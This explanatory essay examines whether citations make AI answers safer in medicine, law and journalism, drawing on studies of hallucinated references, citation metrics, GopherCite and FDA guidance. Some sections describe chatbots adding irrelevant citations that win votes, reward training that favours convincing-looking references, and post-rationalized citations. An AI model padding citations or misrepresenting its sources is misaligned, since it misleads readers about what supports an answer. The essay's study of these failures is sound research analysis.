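# Citations as a safety measure for AI answers in healthcare, law and journalism

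## Hallucination, misattribution and how a cited answer is made

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting what text is likely to come next, and likely text is sometimes false. One proposed safeguard is for the system to cite a source for each claim in its answer, which the reader can open and inspect. Much of the urgency comes from medicine, law and journalism, where false statements can injure patients, lose cases and attribute to people things they never said.

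In medicine, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* that 18 of the 30 references in a published paper on urinary-diversion surgery were to work that does not exist. In law, a New York court publicly censured a lawyer in November 2025. Charlotin, who keeps the database *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts three misrepresented cases in that matter. In journalism, the New York Times printed an AI tool's summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, as a quotation from him. The newspaper had to publish a correction, which Columbia Journalism Review called humiliating.

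### Kinds of error

A hallucination is plausible output that is false or unsupported by the sources it should rest on. The term covers errors that need different remedies, so it helps to divide them into types.

A fabricated source is a cited paper, case, article, quotation or link that does not exist, like the surgery paper's 18 references. Misattribution means crediting a real source or person with something it or they did not say, as the lawyer in New York did with three court decisions. An altered quotation is a misattribution because it presents changed words as the speaker's own. According to the Times's note on the Poilievre story, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Poilievre had not called party-switching politicians turncoats in the speech at issue. A wholly invented quotation from a real person is both fabricated and misattributed. An unsupported claim is one that the cited passage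 neither states nor entails, though it may well be true.

Altered quotations are hard to spot because they look like accurate ones. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes a book that was published with 26 faulty quotations after five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Different kinds of error also occur together. For Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 case that made lawyers aware of the problem, Charlotin lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

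Definitions in the research literature often group incorrect claims with unsupported ones. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) define a medical hallucination as any output that is factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative evidence in ways that could alter a clinical decision. This definition is sensible for counting dangers to patients, but it obscures the main difficulty in judging citations, because a claim can be incorrect or unsupported without being both.

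One answer about the James Webb Space Telescope contains examples of three of the four combinations. It comes from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which examined chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. An example of the fourth involves bixonimania, an eye disease that the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team made up in 2024. They described it in two hoax preprints (papers posted without peer review) to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT all did, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

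| | The cited page supports the claim | The cited page does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Webb will study the next interstellar visitor," cited to a NASA page about that plan | "Webb has photographed the Pillars of Creation," cited to a NASA page about an exoplanet |
| False | "Bixonimania is an eye condition linked to screen use," cited to one of the hoax preprints | "Webb took the first direct image of an exoplanet," cited to a NASA page on the first exoplanet Webb confirmed (a telescope on the ground took the first such image in 2004) |

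Readers can detect an unsupported claim, whether true or false, by opening the cited source. If the source does contain the claim, they can't tell that the claim is false unless something else in the source shows it. At least one bixonimania preprint included a statement that the entire paper was made up. Some scientists cited the preprints anyway, presumably without reading them.

An answer is verifiable if a reader can check its claims against identified, accessible sources with reasonable effort. A verifiable answer can still be false, and Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they measured verifiability, not truth.

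### Three ways to produce a citation

The simplest way to produce a cited answer is to have the model recall a source from training. A model trained on millions of reference lists writes a reference as it writes any other text, one likely piece at a time, without checking a catalog. The pieces are a surname common in the field, a title in the field's usual style, a journal, a year and an identifier of the right length.

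How well a model recalls a reference depends heavily on how often that reference appeared in its training text. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for that frequency and found near-verbatim recall only above about 1,000 citations, which few papers reach. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) adds model size as a second factor. Recall is worst for obscure sources, which is a problem for a lawyer who needs one particular appellate ruling or a doctor with a rare case.

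The published surgery paper doesn't show which model, if any, made up its references, so Topaz and colleagues tested models directly. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that did not appear in any index, and 31.8% were correct in every detail.

Much of the rest mixed real and invented parts. When a model from any year named a real paper with a working identifier, it usually got the journal and year right. It got the author list right only about half the time; otherwise, it typically kept the real first author and invented the coauthors. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. The test may be somewhat harsh, since 50 of the 69 gaps had held a fabricated reference in print and perhaps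 no real paper fits some of them. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52.1% of prompts, though 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents first, and the model then writes from them. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, found this order in 58% of the methods that draw on outside evidence. The process runs roughly as follows, and each step can introduce its own errors.

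1. The system turns the question into a search and fetches documents. A poor search returns pages that are off the subject, out of date or false. A hoax preprint gets in here.
2. Software cuts the documents into passages and gives the model the closest matches, each with a number. A cut can separate a finding from its exceptions or a quotation from its speaker.
3. The model writes, with the passages in view but with everything it absorbed in training still at work. It can overstate a passage, merge two of them, or put a paraphrase in quotation marks.
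4. The model places a number after a sentence and the software turns the number into a link. The number may be the wrong one, or the passage may cover only half the sentence.

Fabricated sources mostly disappear because, in the last step, the model picks from a list of real documents that the software has just fetched. Misattribution persists because the model still generates each sentence by prediction, with no similar constraint on what it writes. A working link shows that the cited page exists, but not that it supports the sentence.

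Some systems seem to compose web addresses themselves instead of copying them from search results. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected links from ten search-enabled systems, most of them models from 2024 and 2025. They classed a link as hallucinated if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy from any date. Between 3% and 13% of links met that test, depending on the system. For four OpenAI models, every dead link met it, which suggests that the models wrote the addresses without using the search results, though Rao and colleagues could not see inside the systems to confirm this. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for testing links, dead links fell below 1%. Checking whether a page supports the sentence that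 cites it still requires reading the page.

The remaining method is to attach sources after writing. The model drafts an answer from memory, then software splits the draft into claims, searches for each one and cites the best match. Careful versions rewrite or delete a claim that has no match. But any errors of memory are already in the draft before the search starts, and searching for a false claim tends to return pages that use the same words. For example, a page about the right drug can look like a match even if it says nothing about the stated dose.

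*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared adding citations after an answer is written with citing during writing. Human judges found every claim properly backed in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% of answers with citations written along with the text. Citing during writing was stricter in a fact-checking test, where its best version scored 94% for correct citation but covered only 27% of the sources it should have cited. Adding citations afterwards scored about 75% on both measures. Nearly all of these results come from one small model with 8 billion parameters, so the ranking may not carry over to large commercial systems. The finding that retrieval improved both approaches more than anything else did seems more reliable. In the same fact-checking test, retrieval raised the correctness of citations written along with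 the text from 27% to 77%.

A faithful citation points to a source the model used in forming the claim. A model given the right documents can still answer from memory and then cite whichever passage agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) named this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. The rate looks lower in newer work by Khan and Bhuyan (2026), whose *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* puts it at about one citation in seven on questions drawn from Wikipedia. They also found that training search agents with rewards for correct answers did not reduce post-rationalization. An unfaithful citation that happens to support the claim is enough for a reader who only wants to check the claim, but it misleads one who takes it as a record of where the answer came from.

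### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues defined the two measures that most of this research uses. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations. They counted every statement about the outside world as needing support, even "The Pope is Catholic," because what is obvious to some readers is new to others. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of its statement still counts if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

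An answer might have five statements and six citations. The first and third statements each have one citation that fully supports them. The second, that cycling improves the heart and lowers cholesterol, has two citations. One page supports the claim about the heart and the other supports the claim about cholesterol, so both citations count. The fourth statement's only citation is to an irrelevant page. The fifth statement's only citation supports half of the statement, and nothing supports the other half, so that citation doesn't count. Three of the five statements are fully supported, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%.

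Citation recall and citation precision are each easy to inflate alone. A system could get high recall but very low precision by citing every available source after each sentence. It could get perfect precision by citing a source for one safe sentence and none for the rest. Neither measures truth or faithfulness. The terms also vary between papers. Saxena and colleagues, for instance, use "citation recall" for the share of a known list of correct sources that the system cites.

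The 2023 audit applied the measures to four products. Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each, including old Google searches, fresh questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained annotators compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

| System (early 2023) | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
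|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat, which hardly cited at all, lowers the average recall; the other three average 65%. These figures are for early products and are too old to represent AI search now.

The finding people remember is that systems with higher citation precision tended to give answers that annotators found less useful, with a correlation of −0.96 (see the last two columns). Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some systems copy from their sources. Bing Chat stayed closest to its sources' wording, which made its citations accurate but its answers sometimes irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied material on biological evolution. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks,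 because it can be reproduced from the table's four averages and so rests on four data points, and the usefulness scores differ by less than a third of a point. Still, YouChat's results show that a system can please its readers while citing badly.

### Trust, checking and reliance

How readers use a citation is a separate question from how good it is. Trust is an attitude toward an answer, which researchers usually measure with ratings. Reliance is acting on the answer or adopting it, and overreliance is doing so when the answer is wrong. Checking comes between trust and reliance. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, divide it into attempted and successful checking, since a reader can open the source and still miss the error. Trust, checking and reliance need not rise or fall together. A hospital doctor who distrusts a chatbot may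 still use its suggested dose at the end of a long shift, and a reporter who trusts it may check every quotation out of habit.

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments and found that nearly all measured reliance, while few directly measured skepticism or checking. So when a study reports that citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, the claim that people opened the links is often a guess.

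An answer can also invoke an authority without giving the reader a source to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, give the example of an assistant that writes "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday" but doesn't provide the notice. They analyzed two existing collections of chatbot conversations, which run to 2025. Of the answers containing something to check, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The gap is very wide, although exporting the conversations may have stripped some links.

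People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what to do. Some think verifiable answers are safer because a reader who can open the source has a chance to catch the error. Others think citations give false assurance by making wrong answers seem credible when nobody opens the sources. A third group wants to remove errors before anyone reads them, by improving models, checking answers automatically and having models decline to answer some questions. A fourth places the duty on the doctor, lawyer or journalist who uses the answer, whatever the tool provides.

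## The case that verifiable answers are safer

The argument for verifiable answers starts with the difficulty of spotting errors. When a doctor asks a chatbot about a dose, a wrong figure in the fluent reply looks exactly like a right one. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, concluded that language models are "trustworthy only once the answers are independently verified." If someone has to verify the answer anyway, the system may as well fetch the evidence and put it next to the claim.

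Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Readers often can't tell a fluent error from a true statement just by reading it.
2. Checking a claim against a named passage costs less than researching the claim afresh.
3. Some readers will therefore check, and some of their checks will catch errors before anyone is harmed.
4. Even if nobody checks in time, citations leave a trail that lets other people audit the answer, correct it and work out who was at fault.

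The first three claims are empirical and could be false, or true in one profession and false in another. The fourth is partly true by design, since a stored citation is a record, but whether anyone uses the record is also an empirical question. Fetching documents to cite may well make a model more accurate, but none of the four claims depends on that, so the argument would still apply to a system whose error rate never changed.

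### How well the premises hold up

There is decent evidence that fluency hides errors. In *WebGPT*, a paper on an early web-browsing model, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) did not directly test whether their model hallucinated less than its predecessor, because their paid raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators got worse at recognizing chatbot errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

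As models become more accurate, their wrong answers may become harder to catch. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether a model's explanation helps a rater judge if its answer is correct. Across seven models and five sets of mathematical and factual questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mostly because of their wrong answers. In one small model, training on human preferences made errors harder to catch. Among wrong arithmetic answers that had looked right without an explanation, raters given the explanation caught 71.7% before that training and 60.2% after it. Rewording the explanations or adding statements of confidence didn't help. Adding the results of an outside fact-check did, which suggests that showing readers sources may help too.

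But all of those raters were AI models. When Zhu and colleagues ran a separate study with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition mathematics problems, the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. So people can usually judge an answer when they can redo the work themselves. The premise is most plausible for claims they can't check this way, such as the results of a drug trial, which a doctor can't rerun at the bedside.

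The evidence on how long checking takes is more direct. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI-extracted facts about three science news articles, with about 30% of the facts deliberately wrong. People who had the whole article took 45.8 seconds per correct judgment. People who saw only the three most relevant paragraphs took 33.0 seconds, with similar accuracy (83.1% against 85.7%, not a statistically significant difference). The comparison probably understates the time saved, because even the slower group was given the right article, which someone researching a claim afresh would have to find first.

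A third group saw an AI-written explanation instead of source text. They were fastest, at 25.4 seconds, but they accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were right, and they missed more of the errors. Being faster doesn't help if people skip the judgment, and the source's own words seem to have helped the paragraph group. How the system selects those words also matters. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people verified claims successfully 94% of the time when the system ranked the evidence sentences, compared with 74% when it selected a set of them. They also read fewer sentences when the evidence was ranked.

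Neither study shows that people check when nobody makes them. Irons and colleagues dropped responses from participants who hadn't opened the supporting material. That made sense for measuring how much effort a check takes, but it excluded the people who matter for the third premise. The premise requires only "some" checks, which could be very few. Whether citations are worth much depends on how many checks people make, and reasoning alone can't establish that.

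A trail of citations is useful even to people who never saw the original answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proposes a design rule called provenance binding, under which every claim carries a pointer to its source as structured data that software can look up. A reference in ordinary text isn't enough, because a model can make one up. If a claim is fabricated, its pointer leads either to a source that doesn't support it or to no source, and an auditor can detect both. A hospital that learned a guideline had been withdrawn could search its records for every answer that had cited it. Pointers are less reliable for finding out why the system went wrong, because models sometimes cite pages they didn't use.

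### WebGPT and GopherCite

Researchers built the first well-known citing models because people found it hard to grade answers for accuracy, a narrower problem than public safety.

WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that could search and navigate the web in a text-only browser. When it quoted an extract from a page, the system saved the extract as a reference, and the model then wrote its answer from the saved extracts. Nakano and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human browsing sessions. They then asked people which of two answers was better and used their choices to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people will prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

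The references were meant to help raters judge the answers. Judging whether an arbitrary claim is true can take expertise and hours of research, and two careful people may still disagree. Judging whether a given passage supports the claim is much easier, and so is writing a procedure that different raters will apply the same way. The references also help users, who can check the sources themselves.

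Nakano and colleagues also warned that this kind of training rewards a model for references that raters find convincing, whether or not they fairly represent the evidence. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models. WebGPT sometimes drew on unreliable pages. For example, when asked whether a wish made in a dream would succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

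DeepMind's GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues describe, followed a few months later. It backed each answer with a single verbatim quote, whereas LaMDA, a Google chatbot of the same period, showed only a web address. A quote is easier to check, because a link to a long document leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence.

Menick and colleagues showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a few examples of an answer followed by a document title and a supporting quote. The model then produced tens of thousands of candidates in that format, and human raters judged whether each reply was plausible and whether the quote supported it. The researchers briefly trained the model to use the format on about 5,000 good examples, after which it copied quotes perfectly about 75% of the time. To prevent the remaining copying errors, the software restricted the model's quotes to text that appeared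 in the retrieved document. This makes altered quotations impossible, but it does not make the quotations relevant.

Menick and colleagues used human preferences to improve relevance. Raters compared pairs of answers, and a reward model trained on some 33,000 of these comparisons learned to predict which answer they would prefer and whether they would call each answer plausible and supported. The model received only the answer and the quote, as a user would, not the full document. The researchers used its scores to train GopherCite further by reinforcement learning and to choose the best of many candidate answers.

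GopherCite used the same score to decide when to decline a question, replying "I don't know" if even the best candidate fell below a set threshold. The operator could raise the threshold to get fewer but better answers. When GopherCite attempted every question, raters judged 80% of its answers to factual search queries both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to requests for explanations. When it declined the roughly 30% of questions whose best answers scored lowest, those figures rose to about 90% and 80%. Human-selected answers and evidence reached 83.5% on the factual queries, with none declined. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

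### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true.

GopherCite sometimes gave a false answer with a genuine quote that, in a sense, supported it. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page with the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and cited a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues concede that the format itself encourages such errors. Probably no web page states that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so a model that must include a quote has none to support the true answer.

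Their other concessions are more worrying for medicine and law. Web pages, including Wikipedia, can be wrong. A quote can come from a striking study that several later studies failed to replicate. Some true claims, especially negative ones, have no short supporting passage. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to list every president's occupations. A lawyer who needs to know that no court has ever accepted a certain argument faces the same difficulty. Menick and colleagues called quoting "just one tool" and thought that a second model arguing against the first might expose selective quotation.

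In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) deliberately separated whether a source supports a statement from whether the statement is true. Their standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), requires the system to supply a statement *s* and a part *P* of a body of documents. The statement passes if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*."

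A statement has to make sense by itself before a rater can apply the test. If a chatbot replies "he was 25 years old," the rater first uses the conversation to work out the full statement, that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports this, even though it doesn't contain the number 25. The test allows some arithmetic and common knowledge, so raters can reasonably disagree in borderline cases.

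Rashkin and colleagues left truth and source quality to other measures, so "bixonimania is an eye condition" easily passes their test if *P* is one of the hoax preprints. This may be a serious weakness for members of the public, but the division is a large part of why the verifiability view appeals to professionals. It splits "Is this true?" into two smaller questions, whether the source says it and whether the source is any good. Almost anyone can answer the first by reading a passage, and a cardiologist has been trained to answer the second.

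In-line citations have become the default way for research systems to present evidence, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, but exact quotation that fully supports a claim remains hard. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models passages from heart and diabetes guidelines and told them to back every clinical claim with a verbatim quote. The best models gave genuine quotes that fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. Most of the rest had partial support. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same passages for better quotes, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so the passages usually contained enough evidence, but the model had quoted too little of it.

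### Reviewable sources in medicine, law and news

US medical-device law already contains a version of the argument. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, which can mean that the maker needs clearance or approval before selling it. Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

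1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It is intended to display, analyze or print medical information, such as patient records, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
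4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations," so that he or she does not rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

The current guidance dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced a version issued on January 6. It is not binding, but it shows how the FDA interprets the fourth criterion. A bare link would fall well short. The FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and validated it, and what is missing from the patient's record. It also recommends that they identify the underlying sources, with a date or version for guidelines, and put the most important information first to avoid overwhelming the clinician. One of the FDA's examples is software that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of studies. It can qualify if, among other things, it explains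 how the developers chose the studies, identifies the full reports, summarizes the strength of each study and shows which ones best match the patient.

The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician probably won't have time to review the evidence. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA used to place this limit under the third criterion, and that it still hasn't defined "time critical." The limit fits better under the fourth criterion, because evidence makes an answer safer only if someone has time to read it.

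In other respects the 2026 revision is looser. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the January 6 version without asking for public comment, and that its commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. This makes the clinician's review more important, because the screen shows no alternatives to prompt a second thought.

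The exemption requires software to give clinicians the means to review a recommendation, but it doesn't require evidence that they do so. It covers only software for professionals. A tool that gives the same advice to patients is still a device under the statute, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules against it.

Courts have long depended on checkable citations. Rule 28 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure requires the argument in an appellant's brief to cite the authorities and the parts of the record that it relies on. Lawyers normally give the exact page. They have a duty to check their own citations, and their opponents have a strong motive to check them too. In Mata v. Avianca, the airline's lawyers looked up the cases in the other side's filing, could not find several of them and told the court. ChatGPT had invented those cases, but it had given them names and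 reference numbers, so they were easy to look for. A vague claim about what courts have long held would have been harder to disprove.

News attribution works a little differently, because readers usually can't inspect an interview. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics, reporters should identify their sources clearly so that the public can judge how reliable those sources are. Readers who see "police said" know whose word they are taking. Checking whether the police did say it falls mostly to an editor with access to the reporter's notes or recording, and to the person quoted, who can complain.

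### When citations reduce harm

Opposing lawyers, editors and clinicians with enough time make it more likely that someone will check an answer's citations. A person alone with a chatbot may have none of these people to help, and citations can then do harm by making a wrong answer more believable. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its citations helped it look more authoritative, so Nakano and colleagues argued in 2021 that any assessment must consider both how often a model is wrong and how likely people are to rely on it when it is.

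Harm is roughly proportional to the error rate multiplied by the chance that a reader accepts a wrong answer. The invented figures below show how the two factors interact.

| System | Error rate | Chance a wrong answer is accepted | Answers both wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without citations | 10% | 60% | 6.0% |
| With citations, much more accurate | 6% | 90% | 5.4% |
| With citations, slightly more accurate | 8% | 90% | 7.2% |

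Both cited systems make fewer errors than the uncited one, but the second does more harm. If citations raise acceptance from 60% to 90%, the error rate has to fall by more than a third, from 10% to below about 6.7%, before readers are any safer.

Checking sources can change the result. Suppose people accept 90% of the wrong answers whose errors they haven't caught by opening the source. If 8% of cited answers are wrong, readers would need to catch more than one in six of those errors to bring harm below the 6.0% for uncited answers. If citations left the error rate at 10%, they would need to catch more than one in three. If only half of all checks catch the error, that would require checking more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

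This is also why trust is an awkward goal for a system that cites its sources. *VerifAI* (2026) presents a search engine that answers biomedical questions from published abstracts and checks each claim against the abstract it cites, partly to increase public trust in generative AI. More trust helps when the answer is right, but when the answer is wrong it raises the second factor in the formula, so the checks need to remove enough errors to make up for that increase.

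The formula gives every accepted error the same weight, which no hospital would do. A wrong publication year counts as much as a tenfold overdose. A citation that prompts a doctor to check the dose could therefore be worth having even if it made many trivial errors more believable.

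## The case that citations give false assurance

Critics of cited answers think most people take a citation as a sign that someone has already checked the answer, not as a prompt to check it themselves, as a doctor might check a dose. In their view, citations raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike and remove few errors. They add that the model that writes a wrong answer also chooses the citation, and that even a correct citation proves much less than readers suppose.

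### Credibility from unread citations

A link can persuade someone who never opens it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) draws on two explanations for this. One is social proof, the tendency to rely on other people's behavior or approval when it is hard to judge for oneself, as when diners in an unfamiliar town choose the full restaurant over the empty one. A row of links similarly suggests that several publishers endorse the answer, although none of them has seen it.

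The other explanation starts from the idea that trusting someone means, in part, no longer monitoring them. An employer who trusts a bookkeeper doesn't go through the receipts, and a bookkeeper who leaves the receipts out on the desk seems honest. Similarly, citations let readers compare an answer with its source, but knowing they can check may make checking feel unnecessary. If so, the people who open the links are mostly those who already have doubts.

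Under social proof, five links should persuade better than one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence of this from a public website for comparing chatbots that search the web. A visitor could ask any question, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for the better one. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, the site collected 12,652 votes on 13 models.

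To work out what people were voting for, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of head-to-head contests into scores. It gives each chatbot a strength and estimates the chance that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. Miroyan and colleagues added terms for features of the answers. With only the number of citations added, the model looks like this:

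log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + *w* × (normalized difference in number of citations)

The weight *w* was 0.209, so each unit of difference on the normalized scale multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.23. That would turn an even contest into one of roughly 55 to 45. Length mattered more, with a weight of 0.334.

The researchers then used software built on a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. It split the answers into claims, read the page cited for each one, and labeled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so citing an irrelevant page was associated with winning almost as strongly as citing a supporting one. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. In some of the "irrelevant" cases, the answering model had drawn an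 inference that wasn't quite on the page, and a voter who opened the page might well have missed the difference.

These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. A chatbot that searches more widely tends to cite more pages and may also write better answers, so people could have been voting for the quality of the answers rather than the number of citations. The votes also don't show whether people opened the links. Voters did seem to respond to the kind of source. Among answers with the same number of citations, they tended to prefer those that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia, perhaps because its articles were too broad or too old for the question. Only an experiment that adds citations to otherwise identical answers can show how much the links themselves influence readers.

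The cause hardly matters for training, though, because a reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, including features that merely accompany good answers. Suppose a chatbot drafts the same answer twice, with three supporting links in the first draft and four irrelevant ones added in the second. A reward model fitted to votes like these would probably score the second draft higher, and reinforcement learning would then make the chatbot more likely to write that way. Irrelevant pages are also much easier to find than pages that support an exact claim, so the chatbot can raise its score more easily by adding them. Nakano and colleagues gave a similar warning about WebGPT in 2021.

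*Search Arena* does not show that a company has trained a chatbot on these votes. Miroyan and colleagues suggest using them to train reward models for automatic evaluation, possibly combined with objective measures such as whether each citation matches its claim. The combination is important. GopherCite's raters had to say whether the quote supported the answer, and a system trained on those judgments gains much less from padding.

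Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched people use citations and asked what they were thinking. The 20 participants, all students at one London university, used the Copilot chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a weekend outing. They knew that chatbots make things up, and commonly said they would check anything with real consequences. But on matters of fact they trusted the links regardless of the site, and usually saw no need to open them. One participant explained, "I don't want to spend more time on it."

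Another participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. One of the links had an address ending in .org.uk, which the participant considered a good sign. The participant opened it, saw the name of a National Health Service trust and seemed satisfied. Then the interviewer asked what the page was about. It explained how to talk to a person in distress, and "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. The participant still thought the answer was probably right, because excessive bleeding sounded like a logical drawback, but began to have doubts.

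Participants who planned to check an answer usually meant to search the web, which is also where Copilot gets its material. Their search could easily lead them back to the same pages.

A sample of twenty students can't show how common any of this is. Seymour and colleagues point out that universities teach people to expect accurate footnotes, so students may trust them more than most people do. The tasks also had low stakes, and a lawyer about to sign a brief has more reason to click on the citations.

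Supporters of citations can answer that it can be reasonable to treat a link as a sign of quality. Patients trust the diploma on a doctor's wall without calling the medical school, and this mostly works because forged diplomas are rare. If cited answers are right more often than uncited ones, readers are correct to trust them more. The remedy for citations that don't support their claims would then be to test each one before display and remove those that fail. Without citations, readers would have to judge answers by something else, such as fluency, which is a worse guide. The participant who asked about thyme began to doubt the answer only because there was a link to open.

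This is a good reply, but it relies on companies to keep citations reliable. If users like irrelevant links nearly as much as relevant ones, a company gains little popularity by paying to remove them.

### When the answer and the citation fail together

Seymour and colleagues re-examined Copilot's answers and found that spurious footnotes were as likely as errors in the text to look plausible. They argue that citations generated by language models may never make up for inaccurate answers, because a model can make the same kind of mistake in a citation as in an answer.

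Readers may catch fewer wrong claims when the same mistake produces both the claim and its citation. Suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong and gives 10% of its claims a citation that only seems to support them. If these mistakes are independent, only 1% of claims are both wrong and misleadingly cited, and the other wrong claims are fairly easy to catch. But if one mistaken belief leads the model to both the claim and the page it cites, nearly all the wrong claims could have misleading citations.

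A citation can give false assurance when the model settles on an answer first and looks for backing afterwards, which is called post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the retrieved document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Most evaluations test only for support. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and retrieves two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model reads the first document, answers "Berlin" and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already knew the answer and then found a document that agreed, the citation is unfaithful, but the text is exactly the same. If it had only looked for the word "Berlin," it might have cited the nightlife page.

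Wallat and colleagues looked for this word-matching in Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They used real search questions that Wikipedia can answer and gave the model five passages for each. After the model answered with citations, they took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin," added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again with the altered passage included. A phrase without context supports nothing, so the model shouldn't have cited the altered passage for it.

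When a random passage ended with the phrase, the model cited that passage in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

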